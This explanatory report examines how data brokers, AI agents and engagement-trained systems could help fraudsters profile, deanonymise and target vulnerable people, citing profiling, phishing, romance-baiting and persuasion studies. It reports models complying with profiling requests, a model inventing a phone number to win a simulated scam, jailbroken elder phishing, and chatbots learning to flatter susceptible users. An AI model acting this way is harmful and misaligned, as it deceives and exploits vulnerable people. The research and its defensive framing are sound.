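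Proving knowledge was easier in the Epsilon case than it might be elsewhere, because staff read the letters and joked about them by email. Prosecutors have less evidence against a seller who never asks to see a letter, although US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. To address this, the agreement required Epsilon to check clients against public enforcement records, review the letters they planned to send and, where practicable, verify that they sent those same letters. But the agreement ran for 30 months, with a possible six-month extension, so these duties expired by January 2024. KBM's own agreement required it to adopt compliance measures, but neither agreement bound any other seller of lists.

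### What data brokers may sell in 2026

No general federal law requires a broker to find out why someone wants a marketing list. The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits who may buy data used for decisions about credit, jobs or insurance, but most marketing lists fall outside it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to bring many more brokers under that act, then withdrew the proposal in May 2025. A 2024 federal law bars brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but it would not have stopped any of the sales to fraudsters in the United States.

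Some states go further. California's Delete Act lets residents make a single request for every registered broker to delete their data, and brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026. Residents have to know that brokers hold their data and then make the request, so the law probably leaves out many of those at greatest risk unless a relative helps them. In January 2026 the state's privacy regulator fined Datamasters, a Texas company, $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker. Datamasters had been reselling contact details of people with Alzheimer's disease and other conditions.

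Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data outright, including health data, so a company covered by the law cannot sell a list of Marylanders with dementia. It can still sell a list of people over 75 who enter sweepstakes by post, because the law does not treat age or a habit of answering prize letters as sensitive. Epsilon's models used records of who had answered which letters.

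## How AI agents can infer vulnerability from personal data

Epsilon could model only what was in its records, such as purchases, donations and replies to letters. Much of what makes someone vulnerable never appears in such records. People write about a husband's death, a diagnosis or unpaid rent in forum comments and posts to friends. An AI agent can now read this material for a fraudster, who once had to read it himself.

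Someone who wants to turn scattered posts into a ranked list of vulnerable people has to collect data about each person, infer attributes from it, link the result to a real identity and rank the people found. Researchers have measured inference and linking fairly well but have barely studied ranking, even though fraudsters care most about who will pay.

### Inferring attributes from what people post

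*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoProfiler, a system in which four AI agents together collect a person's public posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions, without being told in advance which details to look for. The researchers ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 250 very active, pseudonymous Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. It inferred about 86 attributes per user, more than half of them sensitive, such as health conditions and family matters. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed anything that identified them outright.

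Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferences. They agreed with every inference that AutoProfiler had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, and these made up 98% of the total. But they did not know who the Reddit users were, so they could judge only whether an inference followed from the posts. If a user had lied about his age, AutoProfiler could have inferred the wrong age and the researchers would still have agreed with it.

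The researchers then profiled 220 Twitter accounts belonging to public figures, academics and PhD students, whose details they could look up. They first masked names, places and organisations in the tweets. Depending on the model and the group, between 82% and 91% of the inferred attributes were right, although for the public figures another copy of GPT-4 did the checking, using information it already had about them. Profiling one account with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a person would need about an hour.

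The third test used 300 people invented by other researchers, so their true attributes are known with certainty. The table gives the accuracy for four attributes that are relevant to vulnerability. GPT-5 is a later OpenAI model, and Llama 3 is an open-weight model from Meta.

| Attribute | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship status | 92.5% | 89.6% | 77.1% |
| Location | 89.7% | 88.1% | 81.3% |
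| Age | 84.8% | 80.6% | 75.0% |
| Income | 78.9% | 75.6% | 50.0% |

Income was the hardest attribute for all three models, and Llama 3 got it right only half the time. These models are old, and newer open-weight ones probably do better. Even Llama 3's results would be good enough for a fraudster who wants to find people who live alone and can accept being wrong about a quarter of them.

AutoProfiler needs targets who post a lot, but in *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues started from a name and an employer or university. Thirty computer scientists agreed to let the researchers' agent search the web for facts about them. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. Human experts found 15 per person, all correct. The agent took 21 minutes and the experts took 18, but with a different model the agent found 70 facts in about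 five minutes. The researchers put the cost at under $3 a person.

The researchers chose computer scientists as a worst case because academics leave long, well-organised public records. An agent would find much less about a retired bus driver with a private Facebook page. The researchers also tested whether models would refuse, and none of the five they tried with ordinary web search did. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its own Deep Research mode, but for only one person in 30 when the researchers used it inside their system.

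AI agents can also infer vulnerability from material that a person did not post. According to *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), off-the-shelf language models can infer private attributes from the advertisements a platform shows someone, because the platform picked them to suit that person. To exploit this, a fraudster would need to see what appears on the person's screen. Posts by relatives are easier to get. In *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026), Kim, Paek and colleagues used an OpenAI model to extract nine details, including the patient's age and diagnosis, from Reddit posts by people caring for ill or ageing relatives. The model was right 88% of the time in a check of 29 posts. A daughter's requests for advice may therefore reveal that her elderly father has dementia, even if he has never been online.

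### Linking a profile to a real person

A fraudster can sometimes skip the step of identifying the person behind an account. Some people post under their own names, and he can message a pseudonymous account without knowing whose it is. He does need a name if he wants to telephone, send a letter or find out what the person owns.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested how often an agent could name the person behind an online account. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's comments and removed names, usernames and links. The researchers then gave the summary to an agent with web search and asked it to identify the user. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and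 gave no answer in 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

These users were easier to identify than most because they had not tried to hide, and people who link to a LinkedIn page probably also talk about their work. Lermen and colleagues accept that the 67% may be too high for pseudonymous users in general, but they expect the share of wrong answers to change less, because an agent can give no answer when its confidence is low. In two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52%, and between 72% and 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers also tested it on interviews with 33 scientists about their work, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published without names. The agent named 11 of the scientists, and nine of those names looked right, but nobody could confirm them.

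The researchers also built a more systematic method for matching profiles between two large collections. Given a LinkedIn page, it searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for one with the same owner. It found 45% of the owners when set so that only 1% of its answers were wrong. An older technique, which compares fixed attributes such as employer and city, found 0.1%. The method did much worse where people had written less about themselves. In one test, the researchers used only film discussions to match Reddit users across forums, and allowed 10% of answers to be wrong. They matched 3% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

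People who write about painful subjects may have some protection. Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who revealed the most sensitive details tended to reveal fewer identifying ones. A woman who describes her bankruptcy in detail but never mentions her town or job is harder to find. The researchers searched LinkedIn by hand for the ten most identifiable users and narrowed each one down to fewer than five candidates, but identified only one. Location, occupation, education and gender were enough to identify that user, whose profile also included a past family trauma.

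### Loneliness, cognitive decline and money trouble

A person's job or home town often comes up in conversation. Loneliness and early dementia are harder to infer, with much higher error rates.

In *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech*, Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues (2026) analysed telephone interviews with 310 older adults. Their model used both the words and the sound of the voice to predict how lonely each person had reported being. Predicted and reported loneliness had a correlation of 0.298, so the predictions explained about 9% of the variation between people. If a fraudster used such a model to pick the tenth of people it rated loneliest, about one in five of those picked would be in the loneliest tenth by their own report, compared with one in ten if picked at random, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The model was also less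 accurate for Black participants (a correlation of 0.219) than for white participants (0.343).

Structured questions may identify lonely people more accurately than free conversation. Khandode and colleagues cite an earlier study that identified very lonely people with 95.6% accuracy from their spoken answers to set questions about daily life, though they warn against comparing the figures directly. Fraudsters, however, can rarely ask everyone the same questions.

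To measure loneliness in writing, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 15 statements about the author of each Reddit post, such as that the author was unhappy doing so many things alone. It agreed with a human annotator on 76% of the judgements for carers and 80% for other people. The test covered only 60 posts, all of which the researchers had picked because they already scored high for loneliness, so it shows little about how often the model would mistake a contented person for a lonely one. The researchers then applied the method to 28,351 posts from forums for carers and patients, more than a person could sort in an afternoon, and ended up with 387 by lonely carers.

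How accurately AI detects cognitive decline from speech depends heavily on where the recordings come from. *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.4% accuracy on recordings of people describing a standard picture used in clinical tests. About half of the speakers were impaired, a far higher share than in the general population.

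Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, trained a simpler model on similar recordings, then tested it on 22 people in retirement homes. On the standard recordings, it caught 69% of people with dementia and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. In the retirement homes, it caught 70% of impaired residents but wrongly flagged 48% of the rest. Only eight of the 22 were unimpaired, so the 48% figure is very uncertain. The model may also have done worse because some residents spoke Spanish, which the researchers translated into English, and because none of the 22 had a dementia diagnosis.

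These errors are more serious when few of the people screened are impaired. In a group of 1,000 older people, of whom 100 are impaired, a model with the error rates from the standard recordings would flag 69 of the 100, along with 150 people who are not impaired. With the rates from the retirement homes, it would flag 70 impaired people and 428 others, so about one flag in seven would be correct, compared with one in ten if people were picked at random. A fraudster would also need a recording of each person, ideally one in which they describe the same picture.

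Researchers have given less attention to inferring financial strain. The closest figure is AutoProfiler's 79% accuracy on income with GPT-5, which was measured on invented people. Income is also a poor measure of strain, because a well-paid person with heavy debts may be unable to find $2,000 in an emergency, while someone on a small pension may have decades of savings. Distress is easier to infer when people write about it openly, as many Reddit users do. But Du and colleagues checked such details together with all the others, so they give no separate error rate for them.

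### Predicting who will pay

A fraudster with a perfect list of recent widows still would not know which of them will send money, and most may well hang up on him. Knowing how lonely each one is might not help him choose either, because an inferred trait may be useful for one type of fraud and useless for another. In the survey of mail-fraud victims, lonelier people reported more fraud, but in the Chicago experiment loneliness was not associated with going along with the invented government agency.

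*Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring susceptibility itself from text. Its index combines how susceptible a person seems with the severity of the scams they face. The researchers calculated it for 4,596 American adults who had answered a survey about scams, and for the people who wrote 450 posts on a Reddit forum for reporting scams. For the Reddit users, the researchers counted words associated with traits such as confidence, anxiety and scepticism, and used labels recording the type of scam and whether the person had lost money.

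In the survey data, the index separated victims from non-victims better than two existing indices, one designed for software flaws and the other for disadvantaged communities. Neither was built to predict fraud, so they were easy to outperform. More importantly, the index includes past experience of scams, including any losses, so victims score higher partly because they have already been scammed. Mitra and colleagues did not follow anyone over time to see who later lost money.

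No published study appears to have tested whether AI scores derived from people's posts or speech predict who will later pay a fraudster. Such a study would need text written before the fraud and a reliable record of who paid. Researchers could partly test this by scoring volunteers' writing and then having a harmless invented agency contact all of them, as in Chicago. The scores might well be only modest predictors, since even the questionnaire in which people judged their own financial vulnerability mostly flagged people who did not go on to report a fraud.

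Epsilon did not have this problem because it directly modelled how people responded to similar letters. A fraud network that keeps its chats and payment records could in principle do the same with free text, and it would have no reason to publish the results.

### What criminals have done with AI so far

Most public evidence comes from AI developers' reports on accounts they have banned. These reports describe many cases of fraud in which criminals used AI to write, translate and impersonate people, but far fewer in which they used it to choose victims.

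The clearest case of profiling is in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, which describes a criminal who used Claude to analyse "stealer" logs and profile the victims. These logs contain passwords and browsing data that malware has copied from infected computers. Such a profile can show which bank or shopping accounts a victim has without showing whether they are easy to deceive.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes something closer to a modern victim list. A French-speaking criminal ran an online shop that sold stolen payment cards with the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses, and used stolen access to an AI model to keep developing it. The same person had combined several leaked French databases into a searchable service. One of the databases held about 400,000 records, with bank account details. The people listed were there because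 their data had leaked, not because they had already paid a fraudster, as on a traditional victim list.

The same report describes a case where AI did help choose targets. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to gather information from public sources and build lists of people to send phishing messages. The group wanted government officials and drone manufacturers, whom it could pick by job. Finding people who are lonely or confused is harder, for the reasons above. Anthropic cautions that it selected the most notable cases, so they do not show typical misuse.

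OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. OpenAI's wider report from the same month, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), observed that the groups the company banned were mostly adding AI to what they already did. The Cambodian network wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes, which could have raised its income but suggests that AI had not changed how it chose its victims.

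OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The scammers prompted ChatGPT themselves to write some of the messages and left others to an automated chatbot. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the agency probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The agency found its victims through advertisements that ChatGPT wrote. Interested men identified themselves by replying, much as people did when they answered the first Maria Duval letter.

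Reuters also mentions accounts that used OpenAI's models to pose as law firms and approach fraud victims. This looks like a recovery scam. The criminals did choose vulnerable people, but they looked for a past loss, which is easier to learn about than loneliness. They could have used an old victim list or waited for people searching for help.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026). It describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The scammers used ChatGPT to research dating profiles, but only to make their own fake ones more convincing. The report describes no attempt to profile or rank victims. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it does not know how many paid or how much the network took in total.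 Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify. There is no comparison with a similar network working without AI, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT led to more victims or larger losses.

Criminals may do little profiling of victims because advertising and mass messaging already bring in enough replies. Or they may be profiling victims where developers cannot see it, for example with open-weight models. Profiling could be hard to spot even on a monitored service. Lermen and colleagues point out that their method consists of steps such as summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless.

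### What an agent adds to a bought list

An agent's main advantage is that it can use free text to find people who have never answered a fraudulent letter or bought anything that would put them on a marketing list. A 58-year-old who has just lost his job may not be on any victim list, but if he asks strangers online how to keep up his mortgage payments, an agent can find him and record what worries him.

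An agent can also act faster than a list broker, which matters when the vulnerability is temporary. By the time a broker has collected, modelled and rented out a person's name, that person may be less vulnerable. An agent can read a post about a funeral the day it appears. It still has to account for when a post was written, since someone who wrote about her husband's death three years ago may have remarried.

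Posts do not give an agent a record of past payments to fraudsters, and such a record predicts fraud far better than anything researchers have inferred from text or speech. An agent would also miss many of the people on the old lists, since most long-standing mail-fraud victims seem not to use the internet often and probably post little.

The two methods work better together. A bought list can show that a woman has paid before, and an agent that starts from her name might find out that she has recently moved into a care home or that her son has died. Chen and colleagues showed that starting from a name can work, but their names belonged to computer scientists, each listed with a university or employer. An agent given only a common name, such as Mary Johnson, and an old address could easily profile the wrong person.

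## Whether AI makes targeting vulnerable people more profitable

An AI agent can profile a stranger for less than $3, but fraudsters profit from this only if choosing their victims earns more than approaching everyone. AI has also made it cheaper to write to people and keep them talking, so fraudsters lose less money on those who never pay. Cheap AI could therefore lead fraudsters to choose their victims more carefully or less carefully.

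### Herley's model

A useful way to think about this choice comes from Cormac Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* Some people would pay a fraudster who pursued them, and most would not. He can't be sure who is who, but he can score people on what he knows, such as where they live or whether they have paid a fraudster before, and pursue those with the highest scores. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, therefore treats him as a classifier, much like a bank deciding which payments to stop. His profit is:

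profit = N × [d × t × G − (d × t + (1 − d) × f) × C]

N is the number of people the fraudster could approach, and d is the share of them who would pay. He pursues a share t of the people who would pay and a share f of those who would not. G is the amount he takes from each payer, and C is the cost of pursuing one person, whether or not that person pays. Herley instead subtracts the cost of pursuing a payer from G, so C appears only for people who don't pay, but the profit is the same.

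In an example with invented numbers, a fraudster has contact details for 100,000 people, 1% of whom would pay him $2,000 each. He can pursue all 100,000, or use a filter that selects 60% of the payers and 5% of everyone else.

| | Pursue everyone | Use the filter |
|---|---|---|
| People pursued | 100,000 | 5,550 |
| People who pay | 1,000 | 600 |
| Income | $2,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Profit at $50 per person pursued | −$3,000,000 | $922,500 |
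| Profit at $1 per person pursued | $1,900,000 | $1,194,450 |

If pursuing each person costs $50, the filter turns a heavy loss into a profit, but at $1 the fraudster earns more without it. The filter rejects 94,450 people, including 400 who would have paid a total of $800,000, an average of $8.47 per person rejected. If pursuing someone costs less than that, he earns more by pursuing everyone. More generally, a person is worth pursuing if their chance of paying is higher than the cost of pursuing them divided by the $2,000 a victim pays. That threshold is one in 40 at $50 and one in 2,000 at $1.

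Vulnerable people are no safer when a fraudster stops selecting targets and pursues everyone, because he then reaches all 1,000 payers, including the 400 the filter would have missed.

Herley also uses the model to explain why scammers said they were from Nigeria, even though the country was already widely associated with scams. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria. Sending a scam email cost almost nothing in 2012, but somebody had to carry on a long correspondence with each person who replied. Herley argues that the far-fetched story helped the scammer by putting off sceptical people, who would have taken up his time and then backed out, so the few who replied had in effect selected themselves. If AI can handle the correspondence very cheaply, a scammer can afford to tell a more believable story and talk to the sceptics too.

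### What a conversation costs now

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, measured the cost of having AI run a common marketplace scam. A seller offers free patio furniture, asks for all or half of a $70 delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. In each conversation, one of ten current models played both seller and buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, usually by the third turn. Running both sides cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents a conversation. At that price, a scammer would break even if one person in 4,600 sent $70.

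The buyers were instructed to want the furniture, and their instructions mentioned a simulation, so the share who paid is weak evidence of how real people would behave. The cost of the conversation is a better guide. It would be about 15 cents even if a real buyer took ten times as long to persuade. But Squire left out the cost of creating accounts, posting listings and moving the money, which may now exceed the cost of the conversation.

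Most of the simulated buyers needed little persuading. But one type wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again, and paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model went along with the fraud. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, invented a phone number for this buyer in 16 conversations and got the money in all 16. Inventing a phone number adds almost nothing to the cost of the fraud, so a fraudster has less reason to avoid cautious people.

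Profiling someone may now cost more than trying the scam on them. AutoProfiler spent $0.59 per account, about the cost of 40 of Squire's conversations, though profiling has probably become cheaper since. Still, if a fraudster can find out whether someone will pay through a conversation that costs a cent or two, they have little reason to spend more on a prediction.

Cheap conversation also helps fraudsters who start with little money. In an example from Herley, a fraudster has $10,000, spends $20 on each person and succeeds with one in 1,000. He has about a 60% chance of running out of money before anyone pays. The same budget would buy more than 600,000 conversations at 1.5 cents each.

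### What still makes selection worthwhile

If few enough people would pay, a filter increases a fraudster's profit even when pursuing each person is cheap. Suppose only 10 of the 100,000 people would pay, and pursuing each person costs $1. The fraudster would lose $80,000 by pursuing everyone but make about $7,000 by using the filter.

A more accurate filter also makes selection worthwhile at a lower cost per person. If it flagged 90% of payers and only 2% of the others, selection would beat pursuing everyone at any cost above about $2, rather than $8.47. But even the 60% and 5% in the worked example may be optimistic. A filter with the error rates of the six-question vulnerability scale from the Health and Retirement Study would lose the fraudster about $227,000 at $50 a person, though he might still make money by pursuing only the highest scorers. Herley points out that building an accurate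 filter requires data on many known victims, which is hardest to collect when victims are rare. An established fraud network has its own records, but a newcomer would have to buy them.

Scarce human labour also gives scammers a reason to select their targets. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, most of them trafficked into compounds in Southeast Asia. In romance baiting, a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks, then steers the victim to a fake cryptocurrency investment. At one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding people and gaining their trust. They handed the most promising victims to senior staff, who took the money.

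These operations already select people, but mostly after contacting them. One trafficked worker described having to learn each person's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, so that the team could decide whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept raising doubts.

AI could take over these conversations, but the senior staff's time would still be limited. If AI brought them 5,000 trusting people in a month when they had time for only 500, they would probably pick those with the most to lose. Mail fraud shows how profitable such selection can be, since chronic victims provided most of its revenue.

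All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None described an operation that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main barrier to this was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Squire's figure of 1.5 cents, since weeks of daily chat use far more text than Squire's three turns, and the interviews are at least a year older.

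Pursuing everyone also makes it more likely that someone will report the fraudster. Herley assumes that the risk of arrest is negligible, but a report can also get the fraudster's accounts banned. Suppose that for every 1,000 people pursued, one report leads to a ban that costs $10,000 to recover from. That would raise the cost per person in the worked example by $10, from $1 to $11. The fraudster would then earn $1,138,950 by using the filter, compared with $900,000 by pursuing everyone.

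The actual cost may be much lower. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that replacing email domains before spam filters block them costs about one cent an email. Private chats may be even harder to police. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations. None of the tools correctly flagged any of them, and the few alerts were for harmless remarks.

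Herley suggested making fraud less profitable by adding plausible targets who never pay. AI can now play these decoys. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a system that exchanged 18,797 messages with scammers in 2,638 conversations over five months. In the worked example, if each person costs the fraudster $50 to pursue, about 18,450 decoys that passed the filter would wipe out the profit. At $1 each, it would take nearly 1.2 million. Decoys will therefore work less well as scammers cut their costs by automating their side of the conversation, which *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) says they increasingly do.

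### Experiments with AI persuasion

In Herley's model, the share of people who would pay is fixed. If AI is more persuasive than a human scammer, that share rises, and so does the profit from pursuing everyone.

**Romance baiting.** Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers, mainly through a university, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI agent, which ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent used summaries of earlier chats, delayed its replies, made small typing errors and restarted the conversation after a long silence. The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but the researchers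 restricted the chats to friendship.

On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% installed it for the AI partner and 18% for the human. They also reported trusting the AI partner more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some briefly suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human.

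The difference in compliance is about six people. The AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners also had far less practice than real scammers. Because the researchers told volunteers to keep talking, the experiment can't show how many people would have ignored a stranger's first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

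The result suggests that an AI agent can gain people's trust over a week at least as well as a briefly trained person. But the volunteers were not chosen for being vulnerable, so the experiment tested persuasion rather than targeting. If an agent can persuade people who are not especially vulnerable, a fraudster has less need to search for those who are.

**Personalised phishing.** A phishing email tries to get the recipient to open a harmful link or give away information. Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, into four groups and sent each person one email. In the group whose emails an AI system had researched and written for each recipient, 54% clicked the link. When a person had checked the AI emails, 56% clicked. The click rate was 54% for a single email written by human experts and 12% for ordinary spam.

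Researching and writing a personalized email by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes, while the AI system did it for about four cents. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks would lead to a payment, averaging $136. On that basis, a scammer using AI would earn about $95 an hour more than the average Russian wage, while one sending expert-written emails would earn $2 an hour less than that wage. The AI system would cost about $16,000 to build, which the scammer would recover after emailing roughly 10,000 people. These profit estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money.

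In this study, the AI system used personal data to tailor messages to recipients, not to choose the recipients. Profiling can therefore become more common even if scammers become less selective. For example, a scammer might profile all 10,000 people and write to each of them.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers recruited through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The emails came from templates, including one offering free coffee at a charity event. Each person received one to three emails, 268 in all, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link.

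The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI made the emails more effective. It also did not include younger people, so it cannot show whether older people were easier to deceive. The volunteers knew they were taking part in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Clicking led only to a page that explained the study, and many people who click a real phishing link stop before they lose anything. One 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

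If 2.35% of clicks led to a $136 payment, as Heiding and colleagues assumed, an 11% click rate would earn a fraudster about 36 cents for each person he emailed, at a cost of about 12 cents. The payment rate and amount are guesses, but they suggest that a fraudster could profit by sending such emails to every older person whose address he had.

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all played by language models. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, they defrauded 41% of the users if they could share information privately and 17% if they couldn't. The rates depend heavily on which model plays the users. In tests with a different fraudster model, switching the users to a stronger model cut the share defrauded from 11% to 1%. The simulation suggests that sharing information about victims helps fraudsters,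 but it can't predict how many real people would pay.

### Field data on AI and losses

The most detailed figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Scammers often buy their tools with cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2026), so Chainalysis can identify operations that have dealt with sellers of AI tools. These AI-linked operations took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

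AI-linked operations seem to take more money mainly because they receive more payments. They took $4,838 a day, against $518 for other operations, Tom's Hardware reports. They also received 35.1 transfers a day against 3.89, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. That is about $138 per transfer for AI-linked operations and $133 for the rest. However, AI may not be the cause, because large operations can more easily afford AI tools and would receive more payments anyway.

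Chainalysis's figures for all cryptocurrency scams suggest that scammers received fewer but larger payments in 2025 than in 2024. The average payment rose from $782 to $2,764, which the company told Investment Executive was a sign of "more sophisticated targeting and victim profiling". The total rose much less, from $12 billion to at least $14 billion, according to Asia Times. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to exceed $17 billion as it identifies more of the scammers' accounts. If the totals and averages cover the same payments, the number of payments fell from about 15 million to between 5 and 6 million.

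Closer targeting would produce fewer, larger payments, but so could better persuasion, a shift from small scams to fake investments, or victims sending one large transfer instead of several small ones. The $2,764 average is about 20 times the amount per transfer in the AI comparison, so Chainalysis probably calculated the two figures differently. Combining them into one account of AI's effect would be unwise.

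The FBI received more complaints from people aged 60 and over in 2025, and their average loss rose by about 16%. Both the number of victims and the loss per victim may therefore be growing, but most of these complaints do not mention AI. beSpacific reports that the Consumer Federation of America has estimated losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for 2025. The federation had not measured these losses before, so there is no earlier figure to compare this one with.

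### Telling wider fraud from more targeted fraud

AI could increase losses by helping fraudsters reach more people, choose them more carefully or persuade them more effectively. The table shows what each change would probably do if the other two stayed the same.

| Measure | Wider reach | Closer selection | Better persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people contacted | Rises | Falls | No change |
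| Share of those contacted who pay | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Average loss per victim | Falls or stays the same | Rises if fraudsters select for wealth | Rises |
| Who gets contacted | Closer to the general population | More people with visible vulnerabilities | No change |

Loss statistics mainly cover people who paid, so they can't easily separate the effect of choosing targets more carefully from the effect of persuading them better. The closest measure they include is the share of people reporting fraud who lost money, which *Send to which account?* puts at 38% in 2024, up from the year before. Better targeting or better persuasion could raise this share, but so could people becoming so used to scam messages that they stop reporting the ones they ignore.

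A better test would be to survey a random sample of adults about every fraud attempt they had received, including those they ignored, and about recent events such as a bereavement, a diagnosis or job loss. If fraudsters were targeting vulnerable people, attempts would become more frequent after these events, even among people who never paid. If fraudsters had only become more persuasive, attempts would stay evenly spread, but more of them would lead to losses.

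People forget messages they ignored, so platforms could run a more reliable version of this test. When a platform bans a fraudster's account, it usually has a record of everyone the account wrote to. It could compare these people with other users of the same age and see whether more of them had recently posted about a death or money trouble.

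## How systems trained on user responses can come to exploit susceptible people

A fraudster who advertises online doesn't have to find vulnerable people himself, because the platform's software decides who sees the advertisement, largely by predicting who will respond. If people in money trouble respond most to an advertisement for a fake investment, the software will tend to show it to them, even though nobody programmed it to target them. Epsilon's models did much the same with postal data. A chatbot trained on its users' approval could go further, because it can also adapt its advice to each person.

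### Why rewarding responses can lead to targeting

Suppose that 20 of a platform's 1,000 users click on one in ten of the scam advertisements they see, and the other 980 click on one in 200. Showing everyone one advertisement would produce about seven clicks. Showing all 1,000 advertisements to the 20 frequent clickers instead, 50 each, would produce 100 clicks if the repetition did not put them off. A system rewarded for clicks will therefore show more of the advertisements to those 20 people.

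The table below illustrates the same reasoning for a chatbot, using invented approval ratings out of ten. In this example, 2% of users are susceptible, meaning they approve of flattering but harmful advice.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the susceptible 2% | Rating from everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 6 | 7 | 6.98 |
| Flatters everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

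Targeting susceptible users earns the highest average score, but only if the chatbot can tell them apart from everyone else. Flattering someone gains three points if they are susceptible and loses five if they are not, so it raises the average only when the chance that they are susceptible is above five in eight. If 2% of users are susceptible, the chatbot would need a cue about 80 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. The threshold is much lower for mild flattery that most people hardly mind, so a chatbot may learn in training to use it on everyone.

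### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Facebook's software then decides which of those people see it. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, tried to separate the two steps. They recorded the advertisements that 132 users saw on their computers over three months each in 2021 and 2022. Thirty-six participants accounted for 80% of the views of deceptive advertisements, while 60 accounted for the same share of views of neutral ones. Deceptive advertisements also made up a larger share of what participants born before 1980 saw than of what younger participants saw.

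Advertisers were partly responsible, because they included older age groups more often for deceptive advertisements than for neutral ones. But 22% of the problematic advertisements, a wider group that included clickbait and gambling, could be shown to any adult in the United States. Some demographic differences in who saw these advertisements remained, which suggests that Facebook's delivery software also contributed. The panel was small, with only 44 people born before 1980, and the researchers did not test whether clicking on one scam led to seeing more.

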